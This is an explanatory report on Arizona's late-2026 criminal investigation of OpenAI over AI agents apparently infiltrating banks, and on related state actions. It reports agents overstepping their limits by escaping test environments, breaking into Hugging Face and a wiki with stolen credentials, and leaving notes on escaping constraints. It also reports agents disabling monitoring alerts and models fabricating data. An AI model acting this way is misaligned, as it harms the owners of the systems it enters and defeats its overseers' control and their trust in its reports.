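# Arizona's criminal investigation of OpenAI over AI agents in banks

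## What Arizona announced and what remains unknown

On 18 November 2026, Arizona Attorney General Kris Mayes said that her office had opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and other artificial intelligence companies that she did not name. The investigation concerns what she called the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents". An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions itself, such as logging in to websites, running programs or making payments. Mayes did not say which banks she meant. As far as anyone has reported, she also did not say what the agents had done there or which Arizona law the companies might have broken.

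The only first-hand account found so far is a short Reuters story, which Claims Journal carries in full as *Arizona Investigating OpenAI, Others Over Possible Rogue Agents* (2026).

### The remarks in Chicago

At a press conference in Chicago, Mayes said Arizona was "very worried about this" and that her office was looking at the matter "from multiple angles". Reuters reported that the office wanted to know whether violations of Arizona law were ongoing. An ongoing violation suggests a regular practice, such as agents logging in to customers' accounts every day, at least as well as it suggests a single break-in. But this is a reporter's paraphrase of a spoken remark, so it is weak evidence of what the office suspects.

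Her office had been in contact with Arizona banks, but she would not name them or say how they had responded. It is therefore unknown whether any bank reported an intrusion or whether the banks said they had seen none. An OpenAI spokesperson did not immediately respond to Reuters.

The press conference was probably part of a gathering of Democratic attorneys general in Chicago that same Wednesday. *Raoul says new Democratic AGs will add “bandwidth” to Trump fights* (Miller, 2026) reports that they met to publicise their court victories over the Trump administration. Mayes is a Democrat, and OpenAI came up at the gathering. Asked whether he would follow California in suing the company, the Illinois attorney general, Kwame Raoul, declined to discuss his state's efforts and remarked that "some of the best investigations come unannounced". The report does not mention Mayes, so the connection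 is an inference, though a fairly safe one. If it is right, Mayes may have disclosed her investigation in reply to a question, without having planned to announce it.

Her office's publications are consistent with that reading. The press-release page of the Arizona Attorney General's Office (2026) lists two releases for 18 November, one about a utility's rate increase and one about a gang member's prison sentence, and one release for 19 November, about a SpaceX project. None of them mentions the investigation. By early December 2026, no written statement, subpoena, court filing or charge had become public either.

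### How "apparent" got lost

In English, "apparent" can mean either "seeming" or "obvious". Reuters seems to have taken it in the weaker sense, since its headline refers to "possible" rogue agents. Some foreign headlines were less cautious. In Russia, Kommersant's *Аризона начала уголовное расследование в отношении OpenAI* (2026) ran under a headline about an "attack" by AI agents on banks, and its text translated "apparent" with a word that means "evident". The Chinese headline of iFeng's *因智能体入侵银行系统，美国亚利桑那州对OpenAI等人工智能企业展开刑事调查* (2026) gives agents' invasion of bank systems as the reason for the investigation, with no qualifier. The Thai headline of RYT9's *รัฐแอริโซนาเปิดสอบสวนทางอาญา OpenAI ปมเอเจนต์ AI แทรกซึมระบบธนาคาร* (2026) also dropped the qualifier, although the article says only that agents "may" have got in.

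Others were more careful. Eastmoney's *美亚利桑那州称已对OpenAI及其他公司展开刑事调查* (2026), also in Chinese, kept the word "suspected".

None of these outlets added its own reporting on what happened inside a bank. Kommersant, iFeng and RYT9 all cite Reuters, as does the payments trade site PYMNTS in *OpenAI Faces Investigation in Arizona Over Rogue AI Agents* (2026), and Eastmoney repeats the same few points. The coverage spans four languages but relies on one source, which reports what a prosecutor suspects.

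### What a "rogue" agent might be

A basic chatbot answers in text, and a person decides what to do with the answer. A developer builds an agent by connecting the same kind of language model to tools, such as a web browser or a command line that runs programs. The user sets a goal. The model chooses an action, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model treats the task as finished. An agent told to pay an electricity bill might open the bank's website, type in the customer's password, check the balance and submit the payment while the customer does something else.

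Mayes used the phrase "rogue agent" but, as far as is reported, did not define it. The phrase ordinarily means an agent that acts outside what its user or developer allowed. It could cover both an escaped agent, which leaves its developer's test environment and enters other organisations' computers, and an overstepping agent, which has a customer's login details and does something the customer did not ask for, such as moving money when asked to read a statement.

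In two other situations, the agent is not rogue but can look much the same to the bank. With delegated access, a customer gives an agent a password and the agent does what the customer wanted, perhaps against the bank's wishes. In criminal use of AI, a person directs the system to commit fraud or break into a computer. In each case the bank sees software where it expected a customer, but the offender might be the developer, the customer, a thief or nobody, depending on the situation. Mayes has not said which of these situations her office is looking at.

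### What a criminal investigation involves

A state attorney general is the state's chief legal officer. Arizona voters elect theirs to a four-year term, with a limit of two terms in a row, according to the State AG Report. The office represents the state in court, enforces its consumer-protection laws and prosecutes some crimes, although elected county attorneys bring most of Arizona's criminal cases. The office's press-release page includes both civil and criminal cases, which follow different rules. Within three weeks in October and November 2026, Mayes announced a civil settlement in which General Motors would pay $220 million over claims that it illegally sold drivers' data, and a criminal sentence of 12.5 years in prison for a member of the Arizona Mexican Mafia.

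A civil suit begins when the state files a complaint with a court. The complaint is normally public, so anyone can read what the state alleges and under which law. Both sides can then demand documents from each other and question witnesses under oath. Even before deciding whether to sue, the attorney general's office can use the Arizona Consumer Fraud Act to require a company to produce records and to examine people under oath. To win, the state usually has to show that its claims are more likely true than not. If it does, the court can order the company to pay money, change a practice, or both.

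A criminal investigation has no defendant until prosecutors bring a charge, and it does not have to produce any public document before then. For serious cases, Arizona prosecutors often use a grand jury, a panel of citizens that hears the prosecution's evidence in private and decides whether to indict, or formally charge, someone. Mayes's office works with the statewide State Grand Jury, which indicted three Phoenix men in February 2026 on charges that included sex trafficking (Arizona Attorney General's Office, 2026). Prosecutors can instead file a complaint and have a judge review the evidence at a preliminary hearing.

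Prosecutors can use grand jury subpoenas to make witnesses testify and make companies hand over records. They can also get a search warrant if they show a judge probable cause. Employees can refuse to answer questions if the answers might incriminate them, though in a civil case the court may let a jury hold that silence against them. Corporations have no such privilege under the US Constitution, so OpenAI could not withhold its internal logs and messages on that ground, even if every engineer who wrote them refused to talk. Because OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, Arizona prosecutors may need a California court's help to enforce a subpoena there.

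The lack of news since November reveals little because grand jury proceedings are secret. Section 13-2812 of the Arizona Revised Statutes makes it a misdemeanour, with a few exceptions, to knowingly disclose grand jury testimony or decisions. The public record would look the same whether a grand jury were now hearing evidence about AI agents or Mayes's staff had only telephoned some banks.

Prosecutors need more proof as a case progresses. They can open an investigation without meeting any particular standard of proof. An indictment requires probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the suspect committed the crime. A conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt, the highest standard in American law. For most crimes, prosecutors must also prove a culpable mental state, such as intent or recklessness, to that standard. Reuters noted that a criminal investigation does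 not necessarily lead to charges.

Three months earlier, in August 2026, Mayes's office had closed a two-year criminal investigation without charges. It had examined whether Governor Katie Hobbs, a fellow Democrat, gave a group-home company higher state rates in return for political contributions. Rossmann (2026) reported in *Mayes Declines Hobbs Prosecution In Sunshine Case; Petersen Calls Decision Political* that prosecutors had found no evidence of such an exchange.

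### Mayes's earlier action on AI

The November investigation was at least the third time in 2026 that Mayes had used her office's powers against an AI company. In January, she opened an investigation into Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X (Hoodline, *Phoenix Attorney General Kris Mayes Launches Probe Into AI Chatbot Grok*, 2026). Reports had described people using it to generate and distribute sexual images, including child sexual abuse imagery. In the Arizona Attorney General's Office's announcement, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Investigation into X’s AI Chatbot*, she said technology companies "do not get a free pass" to build powerful tools and then look away when people misuse them. The announcement cited no statute and did not describe the inquiry as civil or criminal. The office asked Arizonans who believed the chatbot had harmed them to file complaints.

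Attorney General Mayes then sued OpenAI in October, mainly accusing the company of misleading Arizonans about ChatGPT's safety, according to the Arizona Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*. In mid-October, eight state attorneys general sued the company over safety, particularly that of young users, and demanded strong safeguards, according to Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* (2026).

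Arizona's case is for consumer fraud, which carries civil remedies. Under the state's Consumer Fraud Act, a court can order a company to stop a deceptive practice, repay customers and give up its profits from the deception. It can also impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, but these provisions do not allow prison sentences.

The October suit and the November investigation both target OpenAI but have little else in common that is apparent. The suit is about what OpenAI told the public about a chatbot, and the state can win it without showing that any agent entered a computer. Mayes describes the investigation as being about what agents did in banks. Some evidence, such as internal documents about known safety problems, could be relevant to both, but American courts generally do not let prosecutors use a grand jury merely to collect evidence for a civil case.

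Mayes has also joined an appeal to Congress, which the Arizona Attorney General's Office titled *Attorney General Mayes Urges Congress to Protect Americans from Unchecked AI Development*.

### Her re-election

Mayes won a second term as Arizona's attorney general in the election of 3 November 2026, fifteen days before the Chicago press conference. The Associated Press had called the race by the next day (Schutsky, 2026, *Arizona Attorney General Kris Mayes wins reelection, Associated Press calls race*). She defeated Warren Petersen, the Republican president of the state Senate. She had won her first term in 2022 by fewer than 300 votes, according to Ballotpedia's *Arizona attorney general race among three deciding state's triplex status this November* (2026), so a change of attorney general in January 2027 had been a real possibility.

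ABC15's *Kris Mayes, the projected winner, will remain Arizona Attorney General* (2026) reports that Mayes will be in office for four more years, so the decision whether to seek charges stays with her. A new attorney general could have closed the investigation or let it lapse. Mayes does not need to hurry, because Arizona gives prosecutors seven years to charge most felonies. The timing of the disclosure also makes it hard to explain as a bid for votes in her re-election. The term limit bars her from seeking a third consecutive term in 2030, though she could run for another office.

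### July to November 2026

Florida's attorney general announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI before Arizona did, on 21 April 2026, in connection with a deadly shooting at Florida State University (Burg, 2026, *OpenAI Under Criminal Investigation*). *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reported that in June a coalition of state attorneys general asked the company for information on a wide range of topics, and that OpenAI said it was cooperating. The events most directly related to rogue agents came later.

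- **July.** OpenAI discloses that agents in a cybersecurity test escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.
- **4 August.** State attorneys general write to the company about the break-in. Iowa Attorney General's Office's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) faults OpenAI for failing to confirm that its test environment was really isolated.
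- **Late August.** Alabama opens an investigation under its consumer-protection laws, which it made public in the Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The state also serves a subpoena on the company, according to KQ2's *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* (2026).
- **16 September.** OpenAI publishes a framework for disclosing incidents of rogue behaviour and promises to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain".
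- **October.** Arizona sues OpenAI over the safety of ChatGPT. Reuters reports that large US banks are blocking outside AI agents from customers' accounts.
- **3 November.** Mayes wins re-election.
- **16 November.** California sues OpenAI, alleging that it developed a dangerous product without adequate safety procedures.
- **18 November.** Mayes discloses the Arizona investigation.

The Reuters account does not quote Mayes saying that the July break-in led to the Arizona investigation, though she may well think so. The break-in involved Hugging Face, which is not a bank. The only entry before 18 November that involves both AI agents and banks is the October report, which describes banks shutting out agents that worked inside customers' accounts.

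## The attorneys general's case that AI developers may be breaking the law

Mayes has not explained why she thinks AI companies may have committed crimes. Other attorneys general have described at length what they think OpenAI did wrong, and she signed one of their letters in September 2026. Her theory may differ from theirs, but theirs is the best available guide to it.

### If a person had done it

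The argument begins with the July break-in, in which OpenAI's agents used stolen passwords to get into Hugging Face. In *Attorney General Rayfield Urges Congress to Set Safety Rules for Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) wrote for Oregon's Department of Justice that if a person had done the same thing, "it would have been a crime". The Illinois Attorney General was slightly more cautious, writing in *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026) that the agents' actions would "likely" have been criminal if a human had carried them out.

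The attorneys general hold the developer responsible for what its agents do, because nobody can prosecute a program. If the law covered only intrusions that a person carries out directly, there would be no offender when software did something that could send a person to prison, and a company could use agents to do what it could not lawfully do through employees. OpenAI gave the agents their abilities, decided which safeguards to switch on, chose the test environment and was in the best position to watch what happened inside it, while Hugging Face could do none of this.

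The attorneys general also address the objection that nobody at OpenAI wanted the break-in. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, rewarding a model for reaching a goal and penalising it for failing. A model trained this way can learn to take any route that works, including a reckless one. The attorneys general say the industry has known this for years. They argue that an agent that steals a password to finish a task is doing roughly what an expert would expect from its training, so the law should judge the company's decision to run it without proper supervision.

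This is a strong argument for holding somebody responsible, but it does not yet establish a crime. Prosecutors would still have to prove a culpable mental state, and when software carried out the break-in, they have to show that the company or someone who works there had that mental state. Showing that OpenAI could have prevented the break-in may be enough to win a civil negligence suit, but it would seldom be enough for a conviction. The claims about what OpenAI knew are therefore the most important ones in the attorneys general's documents for a criminal case.

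### The Republican letter and Alabama's subpoena

Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird and fourteen other attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 3 August, accusing the company of letting an experimental model loose "without reasonable controls or oversight" (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). All fifteen were Republicans, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. They alleged that OpenAI had run its hacking test without the filters that normally stop its models from pursuing dangerous cyber activity. They wrote that OpenAI then failed to notice that the agent had escaped, and traced the intrusion to its own products only after Hugging Face had detected it and told the FBI.

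The attorneys general also listed warnings that they said OpenAI had received before July. An agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape the company's internal constraints. Earlier tests had revealed disconnected monitoring systems. Employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from several simultaneous tests. If senior staff knew of these warnings, that would help a prosecutor a good deal. But the letter takes them from news reports, which relied partly on unnamed people familiar with the company, so at that stage they were leads to follow up.

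The fifteen asked OpenAI to do three things:

- **Keep its records.** They named eleven categories and warned that a court could penalise the company for failing to preserve them. One category covers any earlier incident in which an OpenAI agent entered any computer system without authorisation. If an agent did enter a bank before August, records of it should be among them.
- **Protect whistleblowers.** No employee should suffer for reporting unlawful or harmful conduct.
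- **Stop the tests.** OpenAI should end internal evaluations that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it had them under control.

The attorneys general wrote that OpenAI "may have violated" state and federal law, citing consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes as examples. They did not accuse anyone of a crime, and their letter did not bind OpenAI to do anything. Dave Sunday, one of the signatories, said in the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that innovation "cannot come at the expense of public safety".

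Alabama went further on 24 August, when Attorney General Steve Marshall announced a subpoena, which OpenAI cannot simply ignore. Marshall called the episode an "AI lab leak", and his office says the state wants to know whether the company's "inability or unwillingness to ensure the safety of its products" broke Alabama's Deceptive Trade Practices Act or its other consumer-protection laws.

Laws against deceptive trade practices do not obviously apply to the July break-in. They mainly protect customers from false claims, and the break-in harmed another technology company. Marshall's office did not explain the connection, but it is probably what OpenAI had told the public about its safety precautions. California later argued its own case on that basis.

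### The letter that Mayes signed

On 23 September, 26 attorneys general wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress. Letitia James of New York led the group, which represented 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026, *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI*). Mayes signed for Arizona.

The attorneys general extended their complaint beyond OpenAI, writing that Anthropic, Meta and at least one Chinese developer had since reported similar incidents. This may be relevant to Mayes's remark in November that she was investigating "other" AI companies, but her signing the letter does not show that she is investigating Anthropic or Meta.

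The 26 also accused OpenAI of playing down the incident. The company first described a few agents going "to extreme lengths" in pursuit of a narrow testing goal. Outside researchers then found that more than 1,200 of its agents had worked together on more complex projects as early as May. The attorneys general added that OpenAI had disclosed its agents' takeover of a German wiki only after journalists reported it. Prosecutors value this kind of evidence because people who hide something usually know about it. A more innocent explanation for the first account, though, is that OpenAI described the incident before it understood it.

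Instead of threatening legal action, the group asked Congress for a law. It wanted:

- federal oversight of safety testing, with experts in charge
- government-led investigations of AI incidents, with public findings
- safety decisions by experienced people who are free from pressure to maximise profit
- international cooperation to pace AI development and prevent harmful superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people
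- no federal override of state AI laws, and power for state officials to enforce the federal rules.

Minnesota Attorney General Keith Ellison compared AI with aircraft and aspirin, which the government already regulates, in *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026).

Mayes's request to Congress is compatible with the position that existing law already makes AI developers answerable. A criminal charge comes after the harm, whereas rules on testing are meant to prevent it. The letter does suggest, however, that its signatories did not think existing law was enough.

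In their September letter, the attorneys general wrote that unchecked AI "could soon threaten our financial system". Eight weeks later, Mayes spoke of an apparent infiltration of banks. Her office may have learned something in between, or she may have been counting conduct that the attorneys general did not have in mind, such as agents logging in with customers' passwords, but no public information shows which.

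### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is the most developed version of the prosecutors' case. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and OpenAI Group PBC, which runs its business.

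Bonta objects to the word "rogue", which Mayes used two days later. He argues that it evokes "science fiction fantasies", when the attack was "entirely foreseeable". He says OpenAI knew that its models could find new weaknesses in computer networks and did not behave predictably, yet it removed their protections to test them, put them in a flawed environment and did not watch them properly. The word matters legally because a developer has a defence if its agent did something nobody could have expected. Bonta instead attributes the break-in to decisions made by people at OpenAI.

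Bonta brings two kinds of legal claim. One uses section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. For this claim, the main accusation in the complaint's introduction is that OpenAI deceived the public. OpenAI said that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. According to Bonta, it was meanwhile breaking its own policies and, in the weeks before the attack, ignoring or missing signs that agents had already escaped. California courts also let the state use section 17200 to bring a civil claim over a breach of another law, including a criminal one. In principle, California could therefore argue that a computer crime took place without charging anyone with it.

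The other claim is public nuisance, under section 3494 of the Civil Code. A public nuisance is something that interferes with the health, safety or property of a considerable number of people, such as a factory that fouls a river. Bonta argues that unsafe testing of hacking agents endangers everyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet. Courts disagree about how far this old doctrine extends. In 2017, a California appeals court largely upheld an order making three companies pay to deal with lead paint in older homes. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids. The claim is attractive to a state because it depends on the danger to the public, and the state does not have to prove a criminal state of mind.

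If Bonta wins, the court can order OpenAI to remove the danger, which lawyers call abatement. It can also forbid particular practices and impose civil penalties.

Bonta alleges in the complaint that OpenAI has lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He makes his allegations "on information and belief", which lawyers use for facts they believe but do not know first-hand. This allegation is better supported than most of the others because, he says, OpenAI itself gave his office the figure. He does not say how many of those agents reached somebody else's computer.

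Besides Hugging Face, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, lists unauthorised access by AI agents to databases of widely used code, public information websites and foreign government databases that hold health records. He also lists an attack in which agents obtained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. The list includes no banks, which would be fairly good evidence that agents did not infiltrate them if the list were complete, but Bonta says it is not. He accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about and of answering his subpoenas with public material and a few dozen redacted messages. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes his newsletter of 22 November, in which he wrote that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety".

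### Florida's criminal investigation

None of these actions is criminal. The nearest precedent for Mayes's investigation is the criminal investigation into ChatGPT that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, a Republican, announced in April. It concerns the shooting at Florida State University on 17 April 2025, in which two people died. Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026), citing an initial review of the accused gunman's chat logs, reports that he asked ChatGPT beforehand what type of gun to use, which ammunition went with it and when he would find more people on campus. Uthmeier said the chatbot had also advised on whether a gun "would be useful at short range" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

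"If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," Uthmeier said in the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026). Unlike Mayes, he also named a legal theory. Under Florida law, someone who aids, abets or counsels a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it. Uthmeier wants to establish whether OpenAI "bears criminal responsibility" for what ChatGPT told the gunman. Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026) confirms that he was considering charges against the corporation itself.

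His office subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials from March 2024 to April 2026 on users who threaten to harm others or themselves, and on reporting possible crimes to the police. It also asked for a list of everyone who worked on ChatGPT, and for organisation charts showing the company's executives and managers on three dates, including the day of the shooting. These requests look like an attempt to find the people who set the policies and learn what they knew, since prosecutors would not need to know who managed whom if they only meant to blame the software.

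Florida prosecutors will have difficulty proving intent, because to convict a helper they ordinarily have to show that he meant the crime to happen. As far as is publicly known, nobody at OpenAI knew about the shooting beforehand, so it is hard to see who there could have wanted it. OpenAI said in a statement to WPTV that it learned of the shooting in late April 2025, identified an account that it believed was the suspect's and gave the information to the police.

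Arizona's investigation has a different problem. Mayes is investigating software that may have acted by itself, and if an escaped agent got into a bank, there may be no human offender for OpenAI to have aided and abetted. The Florida case has a known victim, a date and a human suspect whom the state is already prosecuting. He acted on text that ChatGPT produced, and the dispute is about whether OpenAI shares his guilt. Aiding and abetting would fit Arizona's case better if a thief had used an agent to rob accounts, but the state would still face Florida's difficulty over intent.

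Florida has since put much of its visible effort into other approaches. SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) reported that on 1 June it became the first state to sue OpenAI. The civil complaint has ten counts, including negligence, public nuisance and deceptive trade practices. It names Altman personally and seeks up to $10,000 for each violation, according to PPC Land (2026).

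On 8 September, Uthmeier proposed a new state law with criminal penalties for corporations whose chatbots "engage in crimes" (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida* (Rohrer, 2026) reported that the investigation was still under way that day. He probably has some doubt that the existing offences he is investigating under are sufficient, though he may only want heavier penalties or a simpler case next time.

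Then, on 28 September, Uthmeier asked the judge in the civil case to stop OpenAI from developing new models until it had more safety measures in place, according to *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* (Kveglis, 2026). He argued that the company has admitted it cannot regulate its own technology, according to *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (Perry, 2026).

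Florida's investigation of OpenAI, the closest precedent for Arizona's, has not yet led to a public criminal charge more than seven months after Uthmeier announced it.

### One worry, several theories

Attorneys general from 38 states signed at least one of the August and September letters. Only Oklahoma's Gentner Drummond, a Republican, signed both. No Democrat signed the first letter, and the signers of the second were overwhelmingly Democratic. The concern was still bipartisan, since attorneys general from the two parties reached it separately within two months of each other.

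The attorneys general disagree about Washington's approach to AI. When announcing the September letter, Connecticut's William Tong, a Democrat, called President Trump "worse than useless" on AI. Alabama's Marshall spoke of protecting consumers while keeping America competitive. But party does not predict how far an attorney general will go. Uthmeier, a Republican, has asked for the most drastic remedy, a halt to OpenAI's development of new models.

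The states' legal theories differ more than their politics. Alabama's investigation and part of California's suit are about deception, as are the eight states' October suits over ChatGPT, described in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging It Misled the Public About ChatGPT’s Safety* (Nagle, 2026). A state can win a deception claim by showing that the company's statements about safety were misleading, without proving that an agent broke any law. California's nuisance claim requires a continuing danger to the public, and Florida's criminal theory requires a human criminal whom OpenAI helped.

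None of these would easily support a charge against OpenAI over an agent getting into a bank. For that, Mayes would have to show that the agent's entry was a crime under Arizona law and that the company was guilty of it. The other attorneys general have asserted something close to the first point by comparing an agent to a person, but nobody has yet had to prove the second in court.

### How other attorneys general responded to Arizona

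No other attorney general appears to have publicly backed Mayes's investigation, criticised it or announced a similar one about banks. The closest to a response came from Kwame Raoul of Illinois, who refused on the day she spoke to discuss his state's plans for OpenAI, though his refusal was not really about Arizona. According to Miller, Raoul also pointed out that a recent settlement between the states and Meta had come years after work on it began. He had signed the September letter, so his refusal hardly suggests a lack of interest, and it leaves open whether Illinois has its own investigation.

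The other attorneys general's silence is weak evidence either way, because prosecutors seldom comment on another office's open case and Mayes had given them very little to comment on.

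## The AI developers' reply

By early December 2026, OpenAI had made no known public comment on the Arizona investigation. It has little to gain from talking, since Mayes has not said what she suspects and prosecutors can use a company's public statements against it. Its likely position must be inferred from its answers to other states, its promises since July and remarks by its chief executive, Sam Altman.

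### Answers to the other states

OpenAI's fullest reply to a state came on 16 November, after California sued. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). That challenge is misalignment, in which a model acts against the instructions or goals of the people responsible for it. Pusateri said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports since the July break-in, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour, and would keep working "constructively" with the attorney general's office. In the parts of his email that the Associated Press quoted, he did not dispute that the agents had escaped.

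The complaint about being singled out has some basis. Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, said in September that its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*. If every leading developer has had trouble containing its agents, a jury may be slower to conclude that OpenAI behaved far worse than a reasonable company would. But if every lab has identified the problem, OpenAI knew about it too. The complaint would also be weaker against Mayes because she says she is investigating several companies.

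In October, OpenAI replied to eight states' suits over ChatGPT by saying it had built protections for children into the chatbot and would keep improving it. That reply has no bearing on agents or banks.

### The new safeguards

In a 26 August report, OpenAI said it was setting up more isolated test environments, tightening restrictions on internet access and adding monitoring, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI has also said it is putting much more computing power into chain-of-thought monitoring. Many models write out their reasoning as they work, and a monitor, often another AI model, can read it and raise an alarm before the agent does harm.

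In California's suit, Bonta uses OpenAI's later publications to question how well monitoring works. In early October, the company reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Monitoring is therefore probably the least dependable of the new safeguards, whereas a test environment without internet access does not depend on anyone noticing what the agent is doing.

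The measures are also mostly meant for escaped agents. Better isolation in OpenAI's laboratory would not affect an agent that a customer gives a password and sends to a bank's website.

### The disclosure framework

In early September, after Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki, the company confirmed the incident and promised new rules on disclosure. It said it was "past time" to define standards for reporting such behaviour. Reuters also reported that the company's leaders had known for weeks and said nothing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. In a statement to Gizmodo, OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

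A European code of practice that OpenAI had signed already set deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but a wiki full of agents did not clearly count as either. The company's own framework, published on 16 September, covers misaligned behaviour in general. OpenAI says it will favour transparency even when it is unsure how much an incident matters.

Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe how it works. Any employee can flag a suspected case. Safety and alignment staff review it and put it on one of three tracks:

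- **Ready for disclosure.** OpenAI publishes a report within six business days.
- **Minor investigation.** It publishes within twelve business days.
- **Larger investigation.** This track is generally for complex cases that involve third parties. It takes longer, though OpenAI may issue a first notice before it has finished.

An employee who thinks the company should disclose a case can take it to senior leadership if colleagues disagree. Security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the release of details. Responsible disclosure is the practice of telling an affected organisation about a weakness privately, so that it can fix it before the public finds out.

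An incident in which an agent got into a bank would almost certainly go on the slowest track, because it would be complicated and involve a third party. A criminal investigation would give OpenAI's lawyers a further reason to delay. The lack of an announcement from OpenAI is therefore little evidence that no such incident has occurred. The framework would not cover delegated access if the agent did just what the customer wanted, because that behavior is not misaligned.

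OpenAI published six reports with the framework, about behaviour it said it had observed in the previous six months (OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*). Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October 2025, so OpenAI either took months to notice it or described the period loosely. In several cases, models used outside services without permission. Some uploaded files to public hosting sites without asking the user, and a group of collaborating agents did so despite instructions to use only local files. Another model, which had to find a company's earnings data, searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for access keys that other people had exposed by mistake. It also tried to use disposable email accounts, and finally made the figures up.

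None of the six cases involved a bank, but in one of them a model doing routine financial research got stuck and searched for other people's credentials. An ordinary task could lead a model to a bank in the same way.

The framework is voluntary, and OpenAI decides which track a case belongs on. According to California's complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it acknowledged to investigators. Some of the others may have been trivial or still under investigation, but the gap gives prosecutors a reason to ask for OpenAI's internal records rather than rely on what it publishes.

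### Altman's "some bad things"

On 4 October, six weeks before Mayes spoke, Politico published an interview in which Altman said the world should "accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". He was answering a question about how his views differed from those of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wants stricter regulation. Without that context, the remark can sound like indifference to crime.

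According to Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman says people need to accept 'some bad things'*, Altman rejected the idea that AI is so dangerous that "a single lab in San Francisco should have it" and hand out the benefits. In his view, lighter regulation means accepting that some things will go wrong while society learns to cope. He said he would not give up broad access in return for a guarantee against major hacks, misuse and scams, because people would do far more good than harm with the technology. But he was not willing to accept catastrophic risks, including "a serious loss of control to AI", as Sunil (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says the world should accept ‘some bad things’*.

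Altman's remark was about policy, and most of the harms he had in mind are ones that people commit with AI, so a prosecutor would have trouble connecting it to a decision about any particular agent. His advice to "accept risks that we understand" is more awkward for OpenAI, because Sunil also reports him saying that no lab had solved alignment. It is hard to see how a developer can understand the risk from an agent whose behaviour it cannot yet reliably control.

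Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, objected to "a handful of tech oligarchs" making that decision for everyone else. His objection applies well to banks, because a bank that never agreed to let agents in could be harmed by a risk that OpenAI had accepted on its behalf.

OpenAI supports some regulation, although Altman prefers a light touch. In August, it backed a California law that requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report losses of control, and it asked the state to add monitoring of models during development. Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that the company wanted mandatory national safety requirements and would support state legislation until Congress acted. OpenAI could cite this record to argue that states should write rules for agents before they prosecute anyone over them, but it has not publicly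 made that argument about Arizona.

### "No human directed"

OpenAI has described the July break-in as a "warning shot" showing that capable agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". It wrote this to explain the incident, but the lack of human direction would also be central to a criminal defence, because prosecutors have to prove a culpable mental state.

The attorneys general answer that OpenAI knew what its training could produce, but that depends on what the company expected. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, made statements to Axios in September that help both sides. He said that models' abilities had grown faster than the company expected, which suggests it did not foresee the danger. He also accepted that there were "things internally that we can change and improve", and OpenAI told Axios that it had lacked sufficient security controls. Those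 statements come close to admitting carelessness, but not to admitting a crime.

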